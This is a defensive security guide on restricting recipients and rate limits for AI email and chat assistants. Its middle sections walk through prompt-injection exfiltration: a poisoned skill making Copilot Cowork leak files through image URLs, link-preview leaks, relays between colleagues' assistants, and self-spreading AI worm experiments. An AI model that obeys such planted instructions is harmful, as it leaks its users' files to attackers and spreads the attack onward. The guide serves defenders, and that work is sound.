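According to Microsoft's 2025 report, modern multi-factor authentication reduces risk by more than 99%, but a fake login page can still defeat one-time codes by passing the password and code to the real site and keeping the signed-in session for the attacker. ThreatRoundup recommends passkeys or hardware security keys, which don't work through a fake page, and advises administrators to admit only devices that meet the company's security requirements. People on an assistant's allowlist and people whose assistants can read the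 most should get these protections first.

#### Finding them

Microsoft 365 records mailbox rules in its audit log. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* identifies three operations to watch, and this command retrieves the past 30 days of them:

```
Search-UnifiedAuditLog -StartDate (Get-Date).AddDays(-30) `
    -EndDate (Get-Date) -ResultSize 5000 `
    -Operations New-InboxRule,Set-InboxRule,UpdateInboxRules
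```

The rule's details are under Parameters for the first two operations and under OperationProperties for the third. Searches should include all three, because a rule created in Outlook on the web may appear only as UpdateInboxRules.

The attacker in Reco's case used rules that had names of one to three characters and no conditions, and that deleted or archived everything. Reco collected 501 rule changes from 46 organisations over 30 days, and only the attacker's eight rules fitted that description. Searching for such rules should therefore produce few false alarms, though an attacker could avoid detection by choosing a longer name.

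#### Removing them

Resetting Max's password isn't enough. Mailbox rules survive a reset, and so can a session that the attacker has already opened. Advice from Proofpoint and from Microsoft (2026) covers most of the steps below. The first and last are specific to assistants:

1. Take Max's address off every assistant's allowlist. Under an internal-only rule, add a temporary block for it.
2. Disable the account and revoke its sessions.
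3. Remove sign-in methods that Max didn't add, and any connected applications he doesn't recognise.
4. Delete the malicious mailbox rules.
5. Search for every message that an assistant sent to Max since the intruder got in, and treat the contents as stolen.

The temporary block is useful because revoking access can take time. In Reco's case, the attacker read mail 20 seconds after the organisation had disabled the account. Microsoft's access tokens, which prove that a program has signed in, can stay valid until they expire unless the organisation uses Continuous Access Evaluation.

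The last step is much easier if the assistant has its own mailbox, because its messages aren't mixed with Dana's. In the summary of its 2026 report, Microsoft recommends that every assistant have its own identity and a named person responsible for it.

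## Messages that leak data when opened or hijack the recipient's assistant

The attackers described so far needed to read mail at an allowed address. A message can also do harm when every recipient is legitimate and no attacker can read their mail. It can contain an image or link that makes the recipient's software contact the attacker, or instructions that hijack the recipient's assistant.

### Copilot Cowork

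Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 assistant that sends email, posts in Teams and edits files with its user's permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how the assistant leaked files through a message it sent only to its own user. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

Microsoft's documentation says that Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts a Teams message. PromptArmor found that Cowork skipped this step when the recipient was the user it was working for, and that users had no setting to change this. The attack went as follows:

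1. The user finds a skill file online and uploads it to Cowork. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of task. This one had 81 lines, and the attacker had planted five of them.
2. The user asks Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork opens the skill.
3. The planted lines claim that a service can make document previews for the review. To use it, Cowork fetches a pre-authenticated download link for each recent file. Anyone who has such a link can download the file.
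4. Cowork posts a Teams message to the user, with no approval. The message contains images stored on the attacker's server, and the address of each image includes a download link.
5. The user opens the message. Teams requests the images, which gives the attacker the links, and the attacker downloads the files.

Cowork's activity log showed that it had posted to Teams but never showed what the message contained.

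The attack worked in all five trials, but that is a small sample. An attack with a 55% success rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of working five times in a row. PromptArmor first let Cowork switch automatically between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same injection worked with Opus 4.7 selected, and it leaked more files because that model searched for them more thoroughly.

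No recipient restriction would have stopped this message. An allowlist containing only Dana would have let her assistant send it to her, and so would the permitted-readers rule, because Dana may read her own files.

PromptArmor suggests blocking the download links. A SharePoint administrator can do this for a whole site or for every file with a particular sensitivity label:

```
Set-SPOSite -Identity <SiteURL> -BlockDownloadPolicy $true
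Set-Label -Identity <label> -AdvancedSettings @{BlockDownloadPolicy="true"}
```

This protection makes files much harder to work with. People can view them only in a browser and can't download, print or sync them, or open them in apps such as Word and Excel. Most organisations would probably accept this only for their most sensitive sites. The protection also stops only part of the leak. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), Cowork can still use the content of protected files, so an injection could presumably make it put a salary figure, rather than a link, in the image's address.

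PromptArmor described the case as a design risk rather than a bug, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix. Microsoft did fix a different flaw, which the image leak didn't use. That flaw let code in a malicious skill reach an attacker's server from inside Cowork's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs programs. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* says that PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026 and that Microsoft confirmed the fix on 19 August. An administrator can check whether the image leak still works by having Cowork send its user a harmless image from a server the organisation controls, then looking for the request in the server's log.

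Poisoned skills also remain a concern. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a demonstration of them in Cowork at the AltSecCON 2026 security conference. PromptArmor's guide recommends that an administrator review every custom skill before anyone uses it.

### How displaying a message sends data

An email or chat message can include an image by giving its address instead of attaching it. The recipient's program then requests the image from the server at that address, and the address can carry extra text:

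```
images.example.net/chart.png?note=revenue-down-8-percent
```

The server's owner can return an ordinary chart and read the note in the server's log. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, but a short download link avoids that limit by giving access to a whole file.

Link previews can leak data before anyone clicks. When someone posts a link, many chat services fetch the page to show its title and a thumbnail, which developers call unfurling. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this makes the same kind of request as a click. The data can therefore leave as soon as the assistant posts the message. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people often use through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* adds Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with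 Copilot Studio to the affected platforms.

A trace of who reads an address therefore isn't enough, because the audience also depends on the message. Let *S*(*m*) be the owners of all the servers that software contacts while it previews or displays message *m*. With *E*(*a*) as the effective audience of address *a* and *O* as the set of outsiders, the data stays in only if

(*E*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*m*)) ∩ *O* = ∅ for every recipient *a*

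In Cowork's case, *E*(*a*) contained only the user, but *S*(*m*) contained the attacker.

| What the message contains | When the data leaves | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote image | When the recipient's program displays it | Send plain text or strip remote images | Charts and logos have to be attachments |
| Link with a preview | When the assistant posts it | Turn off previews | No titles or thumbnails |
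| Link without a preview | When someone clicks it | Remove links that aren't on an approved list | Recipients have to find the page themselves |
| Pre-authenticated download link | When an outsider obtains the link and opens it | Block downloads from sensitive sites | No printing, syncing or desktop apps |

### Removing images and links

The wrapper described earlier checks recipients but passes on the body unchanged. A developer can add these lines before it sends the message:

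```
body = plain_text(message.body)      # removes formatting and images

for link in links_in(message.subject + " " + body):
    refuse if link is not in APPROVED_LINKS    # compare the whole address

refuse if any attachment is an HTML file

# Send "body" as plain text, not the original message.body
```

Converting the message to plain text isn't enough by itself, because many programs turn a typed web address back into a link.

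The check should compare the whole address, since a site on a trusted list can still pass data to an attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page, which allowed images from Bing. Bing has an image search that fetches a picture from any address it receives. The attacker made Copilot display an image from a Bing address that contained a second address, which pointed to the attacker's server and included the title of one of the victim's emails. The browser contacted only Bing, but Bing then requested the second address and so sent the title to the attacker.

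Anthropic restricts Claude's web-fetching tool in a similar way. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks such attacks, the tool may open only the exact web addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. This should stop an injection from leaking data by adding it to the end of an address, though the researcher Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design. A short list written by an administrator gives an attacker fewer addresses to exploit.

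In chat, the developer should also turn off previews. Willison (2024) gives the settings for messages that an app posts to Slack:

```
"unfurl_links": false,
"unfurl_media": false
```

For OpenClaw on Telegram, the equivalent is `linkPreview: false` in the Telegram section of its configuration file. PromptArmor wants chat services to offer this control for individual channels, so that previews could be turned off for everyone in a channel that includes an assistant.

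An administrator who buys a finished assistant usually can't change how it builds messages. But the organisation can stop remote images from loading automatically if its mail programs have that setting. A user who chooses to load the images will still send the request.

### Passing data through a colleague's assistant

Even a plain-text message can carry instructions, and the recipient's assistant may follow them. Suppose Dana's assistant may email only people inside the company. Her colleague Tom buys supplies and deals with new suppliers every week, so his assistant may email anyone, but Tom can't open the salary file.

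```
Attacker
   |   email with planted instructions
   v
Dana's assistant   can read the salary file, may write only to example.com
   |   email to Tom with the salaries and new instructions
   v
Tom's assistant    can't read the salary file, may write to anyone
   |   email with the salaries
   v
Attacker
```

Dana's assistant can read the file but can't send it outside, and Tom's can write outside but can't read the file. Together they can read the file and send it outside without either one breaking its rule.

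The same reasoning extends to longer chains. If *A*(*x*) is the set of addresses that assistant *x* may write to, the set of addresses its data can reach, *R*(*x*), is

*R*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) ∪ *R*(*y*₁) ∪ *R*(*y*₂) ∪ …

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the assistants that read mail sent to addresses in *A*(*x*). If just one assistant in the company reads internal mail and may write to anyone, every assistant with an internal-only rule can potentially reach anyone too. Each hop still needs a successful injection, so this is an outer limit and not a prediction.

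A message from Dana's assistant may be more convincing to Tom's assistant than one from a stranger. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested assistants with emails from different senders and reports that requests to leak data worked best when they came from a team lead or direct manager, while the assistants always rejected unknown addresses. The relayed message also avoids rules that keep an assistant from reading outside mail, because it comes from a colleague.

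Tom's assistant has to read the message before it can follow it. That is likely if Tom asks for a summary of his new mail, but less likely if the assistant searches his mailbox for emails relevant to a question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that searches of 11 standard document collections never returned ordinary planted text. Adding a short string of words chosen to match the expected question, for as little as $0.21 per question, made the searches return the text nearly every time. In one test, a single email prepared this way led a group of assistants using GPT-4o to leak secret access keys in over 80% of trials. In a relay, Dana's assistant would also have to copy the string accurately.

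The next assistant may belong to another organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a compromise can then spread along a path the first organisation can't see or control. Dana's company can check Tom's assistant, but not one her accountant uses.

### Experiments with messages that copy themselves

The experiments below tested whether one hijacked assistant can hijack the next, but none paired assistants with different recipient rules. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced the first well-known worm that spreads between AI assistants, Morris II, named after an internet worm from 1988. Morris II was an email whose text made an assistant repeat that text in its own replies.

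The assistant in the experiment answered mail automatically. Before each reply, it searched its stored emails and gave the relevant ones to the model. Once the assistant had stored the attack email, a later search could retrieve it. The model then wrote a reply that contained the attack text and contact details from other emails, and the reply infected the next person's assistant. Because the worm spread through replies to whoever had just written, a replies-only rule would have allowed every step.

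Cohen and colleagues used 50 real emails from one author's account and ran everything on their own test machines. The worm's speed depended on how many stored emails the assistant gave the model:

| Stored emails given to the model | Gemini Pro: spread about once in | GPT-4: spread about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 10–20 incoming emails | 10–20 incoming emails |
| 15 | 10–20 | 2–5 |
| 20–30 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
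| 35–50 | 10 | 2–5 |

When only a few emails were stored, the search rarely retrieved the attack email, but the model copied it perfectly whenever it was retrieved. When many emails were stored, the search usually retrieved it, but Gemini often failed to copy it.

Cohen and colleagues revised the study in January 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the new results, which are based on 2,000 messages belonging to 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one set-up, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant infected another assistant. Over 20 hops, the attack kept copying itself and leaking data almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its success rate with Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.

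These models are old, but attacks have also spread between assistants in newer tests. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw assistants that shared chat channels. The attack rewrote an assistant's start-up instructions so that it would infect others. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In 90 chains of up to five hops, the attack travelled an average of 3.0 hops when each assistant had to write out the instructions itself, 4.1 when it passed on a web link and 4.8 when it recommended a malicious skill. Written instructions became vaguer with each retelling, while the linked page stayed the same. Removing links from messages should therefore hinder relays as well as image leaks.

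*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. The researchers connected assistants in pairs and wiped their conversations between meetings. The first infected assistant passed on the attack in 61% of meetings. Assistants infected later passed it on in 55% if they had saved it in the file that sets their basic instructions, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack designed to steal secrets failed to spread on Haiku 4.5 and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

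An attack can spread between assistants that never message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who exchanged ordinary files and asked their own assistants to read and write them. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops. Restricting the assistants' email would have had no effect, because the people passed on the files. But each infected assistant had to send its new files to the attacker's web service, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack. Blocking that connection removes the attack's main way of copying itself into new files.

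All these tests were in laboratories, and the researchers had often tuned their attacks to particular models. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network for assistants, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no clear success. Spreading a worm through thousands of assistants therefore looks difficult. Stealing Dana's file requires less spreading, because it takes only two hops, and even the weakest kind of AgentWorm chain averaged three.

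### Limiting the assistant that receives the message

The most reliable protection against a relay is to make sure that no assistant both reads internal mail and writes to arbitrary outside addresses. Tom could split the work between two assistants, as suggested earlier for answering strangers, and give the one that writes to suppliers no access to his internal mail. If he needs a single assistant, software can reduce its permissions according to what it has read. Part of the defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) limits high-risk actions after an assistant has read outside content. For relays, the limit also has to apply after an assistant reads mail from colleagues' assistants. Tom's assistant could then write only to colleagues, or would have to ask Tom before writing outside. If every assistant has its own mailbox, software can recognise mail from assistants by its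 sender.

Assistants that need to exchange information can also use fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, instead of free text. *AECP* (2026) tested a related idea with teams of coding assistants that used Claude Opus 4.6. When the assistants could message each other freely, a hijacked assistant's instructions reached a teammate in 19 of 20 cases, and a teammate acted on them in eight. When the researchers removed free-form messages, the instructions reached no teammates. Fixed fields would also limit what data Dana's assistant could pass on, if none of them accepted arbitrary text.

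A warning in the assistant's instructions is easier to add. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas made assistants almost immune, and some persuaded the infected assistant to remove the attack. The warning is worth adding, but it describes only one kind of attack. A message relayed to Tom's assistant needn't include an instruction to spread anything. It could present the outside email as part of a supplier order. A limit on how many messages an assistant can send would slow a worm, but a relay needs only one message from each assistant.

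| Control | Image or preview leak | Relay through Tom's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-address allowlist for Dana's assistant | Lets it through | Stops it if Tom isn't on the list |
| Permitted-readers rule for Dana's assistant | Lets it through | Stops it, because Tom may not read the file |
| Plain text with approved links only | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Fixed fields instead of free text | Stops it | Stops it if no field can hold the salaries or instructions |
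| No outside mail from Tom's assistant | No effect | Stops the email to the attacker |

Dana's company can't apply the last control to her accountant's assistant. For recipients outside the company, it can control only what its own assistant sends, so messages to the accountant should use plain text and approved links, and leave out any data the accountant doesn't need.

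## Setting rate limits

Tom deals with new suppliers every week, so his assistant may write to anyone. If an attacker hijacks it, there is no recipient list to limit how many people it can reach, but a rate limit caps the number of messages or recipients within a period. Caps help against bulk data theft, runaway loops, phishing and messages that copy themselves, but not against the theft of one small secret, because that takes only a single message.

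### What to count

| The rule caps | It mainly limits | Way around it if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Runaway loops | Put hundreds of people on each message |
| Recipients per message | Single mass mailings | Send more messages |
| Total recipients | Spam and phishing | Write to a group that counts as one recipient |
| External recipients | Harm to outsiders | Phish colleagues |
| New recipients | Phishing of strangers | Write to existing contacts |
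| Bytes | Bulk theft | Send something small, or a link to a file |

Calendar invitations, chat posts and sharing notices should count toward the same limit as email. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer who used OpenClaw to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. A cap on email alone would not have applied to any of these messages.

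Each cap also needs a window, the period over which it applies. Most assistants need both a short window to stop sudden bursts and a long one to limit slow, steady sending. Nylas suggests starting with 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. Without the daily cap, the hourly one would allow 1,200 messages a day. One of Nylas' code samples enforces only the hourly cap, although the text recommends both.

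### A rolling counter

A rolling counter looks back over the past hour or day each time the assistant tries to send something. This version belongs in the wrapper, after the recipient check and just before the send:

```
function reserve(assistant, message):
    people = everyone in to, cc and bcc, with groups expanded
    size   = size of the whole message, with attachments

    with a lock on this assistant's log in a shared database:
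        hour = log entries from the past 60 minutes
        day  = log entries from the past 24 hours

        refuse if count(people) > MAX_PER_MESSAGE
        refuse if messages(hour) + 1 > MAX_MESSAGES_HOUR
        refuse if messages(day) + 1 > MAX_MESSAGES_DAY
        refuse if recipients(day) + count(people) > MAX_RECIPIENTS_DAY
        refuse if bytes(day) + size > MAX_BYTES_DAY

        add the time, people and size to the log

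# If the database doesn't answer, refuse.
```

Caps on external and new recipients need one more line each. A careless counter can allow far more than its stated limit. With a cap of 50 messages an hour:

| Careless design | What goes wrong | Messages that get out |
|---|---|---|
| The count resets on the hour | The assistant sends 50 just before 11:00 and 50 just after | 100 within minutes |
| The count is in the program's memory | A restart sets it back to zero | Another 50 after every restart |
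| The program checks first and records after sending | Ten parallel sessions all see a count of 49, and all send | 59 an hour |
| Each server keeps its own count | Ten servers allow 50 each | 500 an hour |
| Each mailbox has its own count | The assistant can send from 20 mailboxes | 1,000 an hour |

Nylas' two code samples have several of these weaknesses. Both keep the count in memory and count each mailbox separately. One also records a message only after sending it, so parallel sessions can exceed the limit. The accompanying text recommends a count that resets on a fixed clock because that is easier to audit, but the code uses a rolling window, which is safer.

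The lock in the version above lets only one session at a time check the log and add to it. If a send fails, the entry should stay unless the email service has clearly rejected the message, since a message can go out even when the confirmation is lost. For retries, Nylas accepts a key that stops it from sending the same message twice. The program should derive this key from the incoming message, as one sample does. The other sample generates a random key on every call, so calling the function again after a failure could send a duplicate.

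Even a working rate limit on each assistant can't protect someone who receives messages from many assistants. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports on iLands, a platform whose assistants email strangers to offer paid work. One researcher received roughly 40 of these emails in a week. The founder said iLands was reviewing rate limits and ways to detect duplicates across assistants. A company with several assistants should cap how often all of them together can write to the same person.

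### What Gmail and Exchange already limit

Email providers have their own caps, mainly to prevent spam. This table compares Nylas' suggestion with the limits that Google lists for paid Workspace accounts and those in Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits*:

| Limit | Nylas' suggestion | Gmail | Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 an hour, 200 a day | 2,000 a day | 30 a minute |
| Recipients per message | None | 500 through the Gmail API | Up to 1,000, set by the administrator |
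| Recipients per day | None | 10,000, including at most 3,000 external | 10,000 |
| Different recipients per day | None | 3,000, including at most 2,000 external | None listed |
| Message size | None | 25 MB on most editions | 35 MB by default for sending |

Nylas' cap is much stricter than Gmail's if each message has one recipient, but it counts messages rather than recipients. A hijacked assistant could reach Gmail's limit of 2,000 different external recipients by sending four messages to 500 people each, and it would still have 46 messages left under Nylas' cap for that hour.

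The providers also count usage differently. Exchange treats a group in the company's address book as one recipient, however many members it has. If the assistant sends from someone else's mailbox, Exchange counts the message against the assistant's own account, while Gmail counts it against the mailbox's owner. An assistant with delegated access to 20 Gmail accounts could therefore send up to the limit of each one.

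Relying on the provider's limit has another drawback when the assistant shares its user's mailbox. A runaway assistant that reaches a Gmail sending limit would also prevent the user from sending new messages for up to 24 hours.

Exchange administrators can set lower limits. Microsoft's *Configure outbound spam policies in EOP* lists separate caps on external recipients per hour, internal recipients per hour and total recipients per day. A security checklist item, Tenable's *2.1.15 (L1) Ensure outbound anti-spam message limits are in place*, recommends setting these to no more than 500, 1,000 and 1,000 respectively. Those figures have to suit every employee, so an assistant with its own mailbox should have a separate policy with much lower limits. Administrators can easily overlook such accounts. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft 365* help page, the university lowered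 its limit for staff to 2,000 recipients a day in May 2025 but initially left the limit for service accounts, which programs use, at 10,000.

#### The limit Microsoft cancelled

Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) announced a cap of 2,000 external recipients per mailbox in 24 hours. Microsoft postponed the cap more than once and dropped it on 6 January 2026. Customers had complained of serious operational problems, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). Administrators who were counting on this cap now have to set their own.

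A reader's comment on Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) shows why a single cap was hard to impose. The reader's organisation sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days each year. That is about 7,600 a day, nearly four times the proposed cap, though the organisation might stay well below it for the rest of the year.

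Microsoft kept its limit for whole organisations. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the number of external recipients allowed in any 24 hours as

500 × (email licences)^0.7 + 9,500

Microsoft lets an organisation with 1,000 licences email 72,446 external recipients a day, counting each outside member of a group and each repeat message. In autumn 2026, it began reducing the limit to 10% of the usual number in an organisation's first month and 25% in its second, and to 500 recipients a day for trial customers, according to Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026). The limit is far too high to contain one assistant, and an assistant that reached it would stop the whole organisation from emailing outsiders. It also doesn't count notifications from SharePoint and Teams.

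### How much data fits under a cap

The most data an assistant can send in a given period is the message limit multiplied by the maximum message size. Gmail and Exchange both accept 20 MB messages, so a limit of 50 messages an hour allows up to 1 GB an hour.

Microsoft also limits how much data programs can upload to a mailbox. *Increasing Microsoft Graph Per-Mailbox Throttling Limits (PUT/POST/PATCH & Concurrency)* (prasath5s, 2026) gives the limit as 150 MB in five minutes, or 1.8 GB an hour. Email encoding makes attachments about a third larger, so 1 GB of attachments becomes roughly 1.3 GB, which is still within the 1.8 GB that can be uploaded in an hour.

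How much the cap protects depends on what the attacker wants. The table assumes 100 bytes for each customer's name, email address and phone number.

| What the attacker wants | Size | 20 MB messages needed | Shortest time under Nylas' caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password | 16 bytes | 1 | Immediate |
| 10,000 customer records | 1 MB | 1 | Immediate |
| A project folder | 1 GB | 50 | Within an hour |
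| A full 100 GB mailbox | 100 GB | 5,000 | More than three weeks |

The daily cap gives the company weeks to notice that the full mailbox is being sent out, compared with about two days under Gmail's limit of 2,000 messages a day. Even a cap of one message a day would not protect the password or the customer list, because each fits in a single message.

Lowering the limit on message size helps more than lowering the limit on message count. If Tom's assistant never needs attachments, the wrapper can ban them and limit each message to 10 KB. Fifty messages then carry 500 KB an hour instead of 1 GB. But that is still enough for 5,000 customer records, and a download link needs far less. Handling these small leaks requires recipient rules and limits on what the assistant can read.

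### How many people a hijacked assistant can reach

Caps do more against mass mailings, where the damage grows with each recipient. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, points out that De Ceukelaire made customer-service chatbots send phishing emails from companies' own addresses, which recipients have good reason to trust.

If a rolling cap allows *C* recipients in each window of length *W*, and someone stops the assistant after time *T*, the number of people it reaches is at most

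*C* × ⌈*T* ÷ *W*⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of windows. If there are several caps, the lowest result applies. Assuming one recipient per message under Nylas' caps, and no groups:

| Someone stops the assistant | Nylas' caps | Gmail's limit, different outsiders | Exchange's mailbox limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | 50 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| The next morning, after 15 hours | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
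| On Monday, after 63 hours | 600 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

Reaching a cap should also alert someone. Microsoft's *Outbound spam protection in EOP* describes default alerts for accounts that exceed a sending limit or send in a suspicious pattern. The alert threshold has to be no higher than the cap. According to Western Washington University's *Anti-spam Policies*, the university's security office got a notice when a staff member wrote to more than 300 recipients in an hour or 600 in a day. An assistant under Nylas' caps of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day, with one recipient per message, would never trigger that alert.

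Under an ordinary rolling cap, a runaway assistant starts sending again as soon as old messages drop out of the window. If the first refused message instead turns off sending until a person turns it back on, the weekend figure falls from 600 to at most 200. Nylas recommends a kill switch that stops sending but lets the assistant keep reading mail, and the message counter could trigger that switch automatically. However, an attacker who knows the cap can stay just below it, so the worst case is still 600.

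#### When each message can hijack another assistant

A self-replicating message makes the arithmetic worse because every newly hijacked assistant has its own allowance. Suppose each assistant sends *n* messages before someone stops it, each to a different assistant, and each message succeeds with probability *q*. Each assistant then hijacks *R* = *nq* others on average, and the expected total after *k* rounds is

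1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ᵏ

In one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, about one message in five infected another assistant, so *q* = 0.2:

| Messages each assistant sends | *R* | Assistants hijacked after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,111 |

With a cap below five messages, *R* is less than 1 and the outbreak dies out. At four, the expected total never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. These figures overstate the spread at larger caps, since many recipients have no assistant or have already received the message. Few useful assistants could work with a limit of four messages. Most need a higher cap, which slows an outbreak and gives people time to respond but doesn't end it.

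### Choosing the number

Nylas' 50 and 200 are reasonable defaults, but an assistant that normally sends ten messages a day doesn't need 200. The assistant's own records give a better figure:

1. Run it without sending for at least 14 days, as Nylas suggests, and log the time, size and every recipient of each message it would have sent.
2. Remove duplicates, tests and messages that a person would have rejected. Nylas recommends comparing at least 100 messages with what a person would have approved.
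3. Find the busiest rolling hour and day for each thing the rule will count.
4. Check older mail logs for month-end or yearly peaks that two weeks would miss.
5. Set the alert at the normal peak and the cap somewhat higher. Half as much again is a sensible starting point.
6. Work out how many people the assistant could reach over a weekend. If the number is unacceptable, lower the cap and have a person approve anything above it.

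Suppose Tom's assistant produces these figures over 20 working days:

| Count | Busiest period in the log, and alert | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per hour | 8 | 12 |
| Messages per day | 24 | 36 |
| Recipients per message | 4 | 6 |
| External recipients per day | 20 | 30 |
| New recipients per day | 4 | 6 |
| Data per day | 30 MB | 45 MB |

Over a 63-hour weekend, a hijacker could use the assistant to reach at most 90 outsiders, 18 of them strangers, which is far fewer than the thousands that Gmail or Exchange would allow. But the 45 MB allowed by the data cap could hold 450,000 customer records, so the cap gives little protection if the assistant can read the customer database.

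Nylas advises limiting the assistant to five messages an hour for its first day live. After that, Tom will sometimes have a good reason to exceed the cap, for example when he invites 60 suppliers to bid for a contract. The administrator can raise the limit for that afternoon and have the change expire automatically, so that the higher limit doesn't become permanent.

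## Testing the restrictions and keeping them current

A reviewer needs separate tests for whether the software refuses forbidden recipients and how often the model tries to write to them. Software that compares addresses should give the same answer every time, so testing each case once is usually enough. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the reviewer has to repeat each attack many times.

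Testing only the assistant as a whole can hide a missing recipient restriction. If the model ignores an injected instruction, it never calls the send tool, and the result looks the same whether or not anything checks the recipient. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. But the assistant was able to reply to those emails and had only been instructed not to, so the result is good evidence about the model, Claude Opus 4.6, but doesn't show whether a recipient restriction would work. Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller model would have done worse.

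### Testing the rule

The reviewer sets up a copy of the assistant with invented data and puts a different random code in each test message. If a message leaks, the reviewer can use its code to identify the test case.

The reviewer should own every outside account and domain in the test, because an address that looks made up may belong to somebody. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that domains people had used as harmless placeholders in skill files led visitors to scams.

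The test cases below suit an assistant like Dana's, whose allowlist matches exact addresses and also covers invitations and chat. The allowlist used for testing contains the addresses of a colleague's test mailbox, the test user, a group, and a mailbox that forwards its mail.

| Case | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved colleague only | Sent | The send tool is broken, so refusals in the other cases mean nothing |
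| 2. Outsider in To | Refused | There is no check, or an empty list allows everyone |
| 3. Colleague in To, with an outsider in Cc and then in Bcc | Whole message refused both times | The check reads only To |
| 4. Reply-all to a thread that includes an outsider | Refused | Reply-all is a separate tool with no check |
| 5. Lookalike domain, such as notexample.com | Refused | The check looks only at how the address ends |
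| 6. Unlisted subdomain, such as mail.example.com | Refused | A pattern accepts anything under example.com |
| 7. Approved group with an outside member | Nothing reaches the outsider | Nobody checked the group's members |
| 8. Approved mailbox that forwards outside | Nothing reaches the outsider | An exception permits the forwarding |
| 9. Calendar invitation to an outsider | Refused | The rule covers only email |
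| 10. Post in a chat channel with a guest | Refused | Someone approved the channel before the guest joined |
| 11. Message to the user with an image on the reviewer's server | Arrives without the image, and the server gets no request | The wrapper passes on formatted text |
| 12. Scheduled run that writes to an outsider | Refused, with an alert | Scheduled runs use a different account or send tool |
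| 13. One message more than the cap allows | Refused, with an alert | The counter resets, or parallel sessions don't share it |

The reviewer calls the send tool directly, without the model:

```
for case in cases:
    code   = new_random_code()
    answer = send_tool(case.recipients, subject=code, body=code)
    wait 15 minutes
    copies = search every test mailbox and channel for code
    record(case, answer, copies, list_version)
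```

Calendar, chat and reply tools need the same tests, applied to their own fields. To test scheduled runs, the reviewer creates one with a fixed outside recipient, so that the result doesn't depend on the model.

The search matters because the tool's response can be misleading. In the postmark-mcp theft, each call would have looked like a normal success while the package copied the message to its developer. In cases 7 and 8, a wrapper that only compares addresses will approve the message, and the outside mailbox shows whether anything later stopped it. Case 7 will often fail because guests are members of the group and receive its mail.

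To test the last case without flooding a mailbox, the reviewer can lower the cap to three messages and send four at once from parallel sessions. Google suspended the Gmail account of Irarrázaval's assistant after thousands of incoming emails and a burst of automated requests, and recovering it took three days.

Administrators usually can't call the send tool of a finished product themselves. They can sign in as a test user and openly ask the assistant to send a harmless message to the outside mailbox. A model has little reason to refuse such a request. If it does refuse, the reviewer should record the case as untested:

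| Did the model call the send tool? | What happened next | What the reviewer has learned about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yes | The software refused | It works for this case |
| Yes | The message arrived | It is missing or broken |

### Testing the model

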